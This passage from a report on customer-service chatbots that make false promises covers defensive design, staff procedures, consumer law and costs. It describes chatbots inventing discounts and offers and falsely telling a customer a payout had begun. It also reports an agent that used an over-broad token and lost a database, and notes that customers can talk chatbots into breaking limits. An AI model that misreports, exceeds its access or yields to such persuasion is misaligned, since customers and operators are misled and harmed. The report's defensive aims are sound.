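These methods need little computing time or storage. For each action, Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder took a median of about 48 millionths of a second and stored 512 bytes. In Xing and colleagues' system, adding a question and answer of realistic length took about 9 thousandths of a second, and the security data added 0.9% to storage. Checking one of Guan's simplest signed replies took half a thousandth of a second. All three are prototypes that their designers tested on their own computers, mostly with simulated data, so a busy service would probably be slower. Customers would still hardly notice the delay, because the model itself often takes a second or more to answer.

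A shop's developers can add hashes, a signature and an outside timestamp with existing software, without waiting for any of these proposals. A bigger obstacle is that the shop may not want its customers to hold better evidence.

### Letting the chatbot ask and other software decide

A perfect log won't stop the chatbot from promising 40% off. To limit what it gives away, the shop can let the chatbot request a discount, a refund or a special price, and leave the decision to separate software. Darapaneni and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's output from an agent's action, and would place controls at the moment of action. For a discount, the process could work like this:

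1. The chatbot sends a request naming the customer, the product and the discount.
2. The issuing system compares the request with fixed limits, such as 10% off and one code per customer.
3. If the request is within the limits, the system creates a random code and records the customer, product, price and expiry date.
4. The issuing system displays the code in its own box in the chat window, so the model never has to copy it.
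5. The checkout accepts only codes that the system has issued, for the recorded customer and product, and only once.

The limits belong in ordinary software rather than the system prompt, because most agents in the airline test broke a written rule when customers politely asked for an exception. The chatbot also must not be able to change the limits or reach the keys that create codes. PocketOS lost its database because its agent found a token that allowed far more than the task required. *aiAuthZ* describes a design in which the software that runs the agent holds neither the keys nor the rules.

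The issuing system should also check the facts itself. A customer might convince the chatbot that they are a nurse and entitled to the local hospital's staff discount. If the system accepts any request marked "nurse", it issues the discount on the customer's word alone. Refunds are easier to check, because the system can look up whether the customer paid, how much, and whether they have already been refunded.

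A limit on each order isn't enough, because customers can tell each other how to persuade the chatbot. A 10% limit caps the loss on a £1,200 sofa at £120, but a hundred such orders could still cost the shop £12,000. If the shop also set a daily limit of £600 on total discounts, the system would stop giving them after five sofas and send later requests to staff.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) suggests a further step, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt and enters it in a public log. At the sofa shop, the system that issues discount codes would sign a receipt for every discount the chatbot requested. The shop would then have a record, not written by the chatbot's own software, of those requests.

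### The odds that an invented code works

The codes should be random. Suppose each has eight characters, drawn from the 32 letters and digits left after removing I, O, 1 and 0, which people confuse. There are 32^8, or about 1.1 trillion, possible codes. If 10,000 of them are live, the chance that an invented code matches one is 10,000 ÷ 32^8, or about one in 110 million. The real codes follow no pattern, so these odds hold however the chatbot arrives at its code. If it invented five codes a month, one would work about every 1.8 million years on average.

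This doesn't work with codes such as SAVE20 and WELCOME10, because a language model that invents a code tends to write one like those in its training text, and a shop that wants memorable codes picks from the same small group. If one in 50 invented codes matched a live one, a shop that saw five invented codes a month could expect one to work every ten months. The shop can still print SAVE20 on a poster, but only for a discount it is happy to give everyone.

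Some people will also try to guess codes deliberately. A program that tries 1,000 codes a second would need about 30 hours, on average, to find a live eight-character code, but less than two minutes to find a six-character one. If the checkout allows only ten attempts an hour, the average for eight characters rises to more than 1,200 years. An attacker can spread the attempts over many connections to get around this limit, but a guessed code is useless to them if it works only for the customer who received it.

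The odds apply only if the model's input contains no live codes. A chatbot that retrieves a staff memo listing this month's codes can copy one.

### What a valid signature or a rejected code leaves open

A signature on the sofa transcript proves that the shop's system sent those words, but not that they were true or that anyone at the shop had approved the price. Both Guan and Xing and colleagues state that their systems can't show whether an answer is correct. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it that authority.

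Signing also strengthens an honest customer's claim. The sofa customer no longer has to persuade a judge that the screenshot is genuine, and the shop can't plausibly call it a forgery. Shops that decline to sign for this reason would give up their best evidence against forgers to keep the option of doubting honest customers. A signed record can also help a shop when the chatbot did make the offer, as in the 80% case, by showing how the customer obtained it.

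A rejected code doesn't settle whether the shop made a promise, since the customer may have accepted the offer before trying the code. The shop can improve its chances with a notice beside the text box saying that a discount is valid only if its code appears in the separate code box. A customer who saw the notice would find it harder to argue that they reasonably relied on SOFA40, which appeared only in the chatbot's message. Their argument would be stronger if they had asked about the empty code box and the chatbot had told them to ignore it.

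## What staff should do when shown a chatbot's statement

In June 2026 CBC News reported on Zack Giacomelli, who had bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from the dealership BMW Toronto in 2023. He faced a large repair bill and asked the dealership to buy the car back. A representative called Quinn texted him some questions about the car and offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his loan.

Giacomelli asked for slightly more. According to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, Quinn answered that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in to "lock in today at 3:30". Moments later a sales consultant phoned to withdraw the offer. He explained that Quinn was a chatbot, which Giacomelli had not known, and that it had made a mistake. The dealership would pay at most C$20,000, which was C$7,162.79 less than Quinn had offered.

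The dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted immediately. The dealership's sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told CBC that an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the price the dealership would pay. Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000* reports that under new rules, only staff will make buy-back offers and the dealership will tell customers when they are dealing with AI.

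The dealership might have won in court. A counteroffer normally rejects the original offer, so Giacomelli had arguably given up the C$27,162.79 by asking for more, and a meeting to "lock in" a deal suggests neither side was bound yet. But the chatbot had called the higher figure reasonable, and a lawyer CBC consulted thought the planned meeting made it reasonable to believe there was an agreement, according to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*. In the published accounts, the consultant said on the phone only that the offer came from a chatbot and was wrong.

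### A $3,000 payout in Utah

Robert Brown, a homeowner in Draper, Utah, had a similar experience in 2024 with Choice Home Warranty, which covers household repairs. A technician got his air conditioner running but warned that it would fail again. The broadcaster KSL reports in *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* that Brown used the company's online chat to ask for a new one. He turned down an offer that would have cost him $1,800 and asked for "the maximum payout of $3,000.00" to replace the unit himself. He said his contract allowed a cash payment. The chatbot agreed and told him several times that the payout had begun.

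When no money arrived, Brown phoned the company. An employee told him the chat was an AI system that had been running for about a week and was "miscommunicating to people". The company refused to pay, but sent a cheque after KSL contacted it.

Neither company's staff seem to have doubted that the chatbot wrote the statement. They refused to honour it because it was a mistake, much as Air Canada's staff did after seeing Jake Moffatt's screenshot. These cases can't show what staff usually do, because customers who are paid straight away have no reason to call a journalist. Researchers do not seem to have measured how often staff honour, refuse or disbelieve a chatbot's statement.

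Staff may be more generous about a colleague's mistake than a chatbot's. A reader commenting on The Autopian's article described a Honda dealer that honoured a written quote in which someone had wrongly deducted a $4,500 tax credit. That is one anonymous anecdote, but a manager can usefully ask whether the shop would honour the same statement in an email from a sales assistant. If it would, it needs a good reason not to honour the chatbot's statement.

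### Eight steps for the sofa code

Suppose the sofa customer comes into the shop at 9 a.m. on 4 November with a screenshot of the previous evening's offer of £720.

1. **Take a copy.** The assistant asks the customer to email the screenshot and, if the chat is still open on their phone, to scroll up and capture the rest. The assistant also notes what the customer wants, and whether they have paid for anything or turned down another offer because of the chatbot.
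2. **Give no verdict.** The assistant says that the shop has not confirmed the £720 price, that someone will check the conversation, and when the customer will get an answer. Meanwhile the shop sets the sofa aside.
3. **Find the log.** A manager looks it up by reference number, or by time and email address if the customer has no number, and stops its automatic deletion.
4. **Classify the case.** The manager reads the whole conversation and decides whether the customer looks like someone the chatbot misled, an opportunist, a tester or a forger.
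5. **Decide within a spending limit.** The assistant might have authority to give up £100 and the manager £500, with anything larger going to the owner.
6. **Give reasons in writing.** The customer gets the decision, the reasons and a copy of the conversation.
7. **Correct the chatbot.** The shop does this as soon as the log confirms the error, without waiting for the customer's case to end.
8. **Look for others.** Somebody searches the logs for the same code and for other answers about discounts.

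The warning in the second step protects both sides. A customer who knows the price is unconfirmed is less likely to pay for delivery or miss another shop's sale. If the customer has not yet accepted the offer, a clear enough warning may also withdraw the offer. BMW Toronto was therefore right to call Giacomelli quickly, but it would have done better to ask about the texts than to give a final answer.

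Spending limits should count all the claims that arise from one chatbot error together. The manager could then settle the first sofa claim for £480, but the second would go to the owner, who needs to know by then that the error has affected more than one customer. Canadian Auto Dealer (2026), a trade magazine, concluded from Quinn that "authority must match risk", so a chatbot can book appointments but should not commit a dealership's money without human approval. The same principle applies to staff, because an assistant with no authority to give anything away can only refuse or pass the customer on, even over a £10 delivery charge.

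Searching for other customers may be costly, because it may bring in claims that the shop would never have heard about. But some of those customers may be about to act on the false offer, and a short message can stop them. It could say that the chatbot gave a code that does not exist, and ask anyone who has ordered or turned down another offer because of it to get in touch. Cursor's makers had to correct their chatbot's invented device limit in public because users had already spread it on Reddit. In Utah, an employee already knew that the chatbot was misleading people, but Brown learned of it only when he phoned to ask where his money was.

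### Telling the claimants apart

| Claimant | What the log tends to contain | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Misled customer | An ordinary question, a plausible answer and no sign of doubt | Honour the statement or make good the loss |
| Opportunist | Long steering towards a price, or attempts to get round a refusal | Refuse the discount and refund any payment |
| Tester | Questions about prices, rights or qualifications, with no attempt to buy | Correct the error and tell legal staff |
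| Forger | A complete conversation without the words in the screenshot | Send a copy of the log and ask for the original screenshot |

Staff can separate the first two without knowing contract law by asking whether an ordinary customer who had taken part in the whole conversation would have believed that the shop meant what the chatbot said. Giacomelli would pass this test. The offer was 36% more than the dealership's own figure, but he is a funeral director and had no reason to know what a dealer would pay, and people selling a car normally ask for a little more. Brown would also pass, since he asked for a kind of payment that he understood his contract to allow. The customer with the 80% discount would fail if the owner's account is right.

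The log is more reliable evidence than the customer's manner, because an honest person who stands to lose £480 may be ruder than a forger. Staff also shouldn't rely on their ability to spot fake screenshots, given how badly people did in Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's study.

A log that doesn't match the screenshot can have an innocent explanation, such as a second conversation on another device or a clock in a different time zone. Staff should rule these out before treating the screenshot as forged. If the shop has no log, it should usually accept a plausible claim that the chatbot misled someone, because it was responsible for keeping the record and would probably lose in court.

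### What staff should avoid saying

Staff should not tell a customer that the chatbot is a separate party whose words don't count. Katie Hass, director of Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, told KSL that companies used to blame rogue salespeople in the same way. She said "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices. Staff can still explain the mistake, for example by saying "Our chatbot confused your loan balance with our price", but the mistake is not a reason to refuse payment.

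The employee who told Brown about a week of miscommunication was honest, and no company should train its staff to hide a known fault. But the remark could hurt the company in court, because it suggests the company knew about the problem and left the chatbot running. The company could have avoided that by switching off payout requests on the first day.

Accusing a customer of forgery before checking is risky too. In England, telling other people aloud that someone has committed a crime punishable by prison can be slander even if the person loses no money. Staff can get more information without accusing anyone by saying, "I can't find this message in our records. What time was the chat, and could you send me the original picture?"

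A shop assistant should also avoid saying "You're right, we owe you £480". If the assistant appears to have authority to settle complaints, the customer may be able to hold the shop to that statement, and a court could treat it as an admission. Apologising is much safer. Under England's Compensation Act 2006, an apology or an offer of redress does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence. Ontario, where BMW Toronto is based, goes further by barring the use of apologies as evidence of fault in most civil cases. But "Sorry, we'll sell it to you for £720" is also a promise, and apology laws do not cancel promises.

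A good written decision is short. For the sofa, the manager might write: "On 3 November our chatbot offered you this sofa for £720. The offer was a mistake, but you had no reason to know that, so we will sell you the sofa at that price if you order by 18 November." Here the manager admits the error, which the log would prove anyway, but does not say whether a contract existed. When staff refuse a request, they should quote the part of the conversation that decided the matter and tell the customer who can review the decision.

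### When legal staff should take over

Most claims over a discount never need a lawyer. A manager should pass the matter to legal staff, or in a small shop call a solicitor, when:

- the customer sends court papers or a letter threatening a claim;
- a regulator, consumer association or lawyer asks about the chatbot, or wants the shop to sign something;
- the statement may have injured someone or concerns their health;
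- the statement accuses another person or business of wrongdoing;
- staff want to accuse someone of forgery;
- the search in the last step finds more affected customers than the manager's spending limit covers.

A shop assistant should not decide whether to agree to a request for a signature. Aesthetify lost its case in Hamm because it refused to sign, but a company that signs can be penalised each time the false statement reappears.

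A call from a journalist should go to a senior manager. BMW Toronto and Choice Home Warranty both reversed their decisions after a journalist called, which suggests that nobody senior had properly considered the claims before. Paying whenever the press calls would teach customers to go to the press first. An organisation that has read the chat log and written down its reasons can give the journalist the same answer it gave the customer, and change it only if the journalist has found something new.

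### California's right to reach a human

From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, will require large businesses to give customers a simple way to ask for a person during business hours. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue, so the sofa shop would be exempt even if it moved to California. Businesses covered by the law must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. After connecting, they must also try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour.

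A business can't present its chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person would probably be misled. Quinn had a human name and sent texts about a 3:30 appointment, so it would very likely have needed such a notice. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under the law.

The law entitles customers to talk to a person, but that person doesn't need authority to settle the dispute. Brown reached a human by phone, and the company still refused to pay him. The law also sets no deadline for the decision, so staff have time to check the log. Because of the limits on waiting, they should promise a reply date and end the call rather than keep the customer on hold while they search.

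In a business coalition's letter about an earlier version of the law, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, warned that the time limits would rush staff into errors and put data security at risk. That worry is reasonable if staff have to solve the whole problem before hanging up, but weaker if their first job is to take a copy of the statement and promise an answer. The final law also accepts "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" as good faith, so missing a time limit when unusually busy would not automatically break the law.

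Customers would probably welcome the change. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Customer service chatbots* (2026), cites a 2024 survey in which 81% of 594 consumers said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handovers into their customer-service products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. A handover helps most if the person taking over receives the conversation and its reference number, so that the customer doesn't have to prove what the chatbot said.

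An earlier California law already requires food-delivery companies to let customers reach a human promptly when automation can't solve their problem, according to Restaurant Dive. Utah has focused on disclosure. KSL's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws* reports that chatbots giving legal, financial or medical advice must identify themselves at the start, and that a chatbot must say it is a machine if the customer asks. Each violation can cost up to $2,500. A warranty claim probably doesn't count as such advice, so Brown would still have had to ask whether the chatbot was a machine.

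### What British regulators expect

Britain has no 15-minute rule, but the CMA's March 2026 guidance supports several of the eight steps. According to RPC's summary, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, businesses should check regularly for invented or inaccurate answers, have people oversee what customers are told, and act quickly when something goes wrong. Speed matters most when the AI agent deals with many consumers or with vulnerable ones. A shop that pays one customer £480 but leaves the chatbot offering the same code has done only part of what the regulator expects.

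The guidance also asks businesses to consider labelling an AI agent so that customers don't mistake it for a person, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). A label would have made Quinn's texts less misleading, but a customer who knows that a dealer uses a chatbot can still believe the prices the chatbot gives.

According to Pinsent Masons, the CMA can order a business to compensate customers without going to court first. That gives a shop another reason to look for everyone who received the same false statement. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that new rules on settling consumer disputes out of court took effect on 6 April 2026. If an out-of-court scheme covers the shop, a written refusal is a good place to tell the customer about it.

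### Always pay, never pay, or check first

A shop could skip most of this procedure by always honouring what its chatbot says, or by never doing so. It could also check each claim and pay when the customer's reliance was reasonable. To compare these policies, suppose that ten people claim the £480 sofa discount after a single error. Six are honest, three are opportunists and one is a forger. All the figures below except the £480 are assumptions:

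- Staff time costs £20 an hour. Paying a claim takes 15 minutes, refusing one and answering the complaints takes an hour, and checking one takes two hours.
- Automatic payment attracts 20 more people who copy the trick. Checking attracts two, whom the shop refuses, and a policy of refusal attracts none.
- If the shop never pays, two honest customers sue and win £480 plus £110 in court fees. If it checks, one opportunist sues and loses. Each case takes five hours of staff time.
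- Bad publicity costs £10,000 in lost profit. The chance of it is 10% if the shop never pays, 1% if it checks and zero if it always pays.
- Checking stops every false claim except one opportunist's.

| | Always honour | Never honour | Honour reasonable reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts given | £14,400 | £0 | £3,360 |
| Staff time on claims | £150 | £200 | £480 |
| Court cases | £0 | £1,380 | £100 |
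| Expected cost of publicity | £0 | £1,000 | £100 |
| Total | £14,550 | £2,580 | £4,040 |

Refusing everyone is cheapest for the shop on these figures, mainly because four of the six honest customers give up. The policy relies on customers deciding that £480 isn't worth a court case. The four who give up lose £1,920 between them, which the table leaves out because the shop doesn't pay it.

That advantage could easily disappear. If the chance of bad publicity under a policy of refusal were about 25% instead of 10%, refusing would cost as much as checking. The same would happen if the shop lost about £250 of future profit from each of the six honest customers. A furniture shop could plausibly lose that much when a family buys its next table elsewhere.

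Copying makes automatic payment expensive. Without the 20 extra claims, paying automatically would cost £4,850, only £810 more than checking. The shop can prevent much of the copying by correcting the chatbot on the first morning, because later claimants would then have to forge their screenshots. But a shop known to pay without checking would also attract forgers.

The table also overstates the cost of honouring some claims, because the shop loses the full £480 only if the customer would otherwise have paid £1,200. If the customer would not have bought the sofa at that price, and the shop paid £600 for it, selling it for £720 makes the shop £120 before other costs.

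Checking a claim costs £35 more in staff time than simply paying it and, on these assumptions, stops three claims in ten, so it saves money only on claims above about £117. The procedure therefore sets the assistant's limit at £100. If a chatbot wrongly promises free delivery worth £40, the assistant can honour the promise at the counter and report the error. The manager needs to step in only if more people start asking for the same thing.
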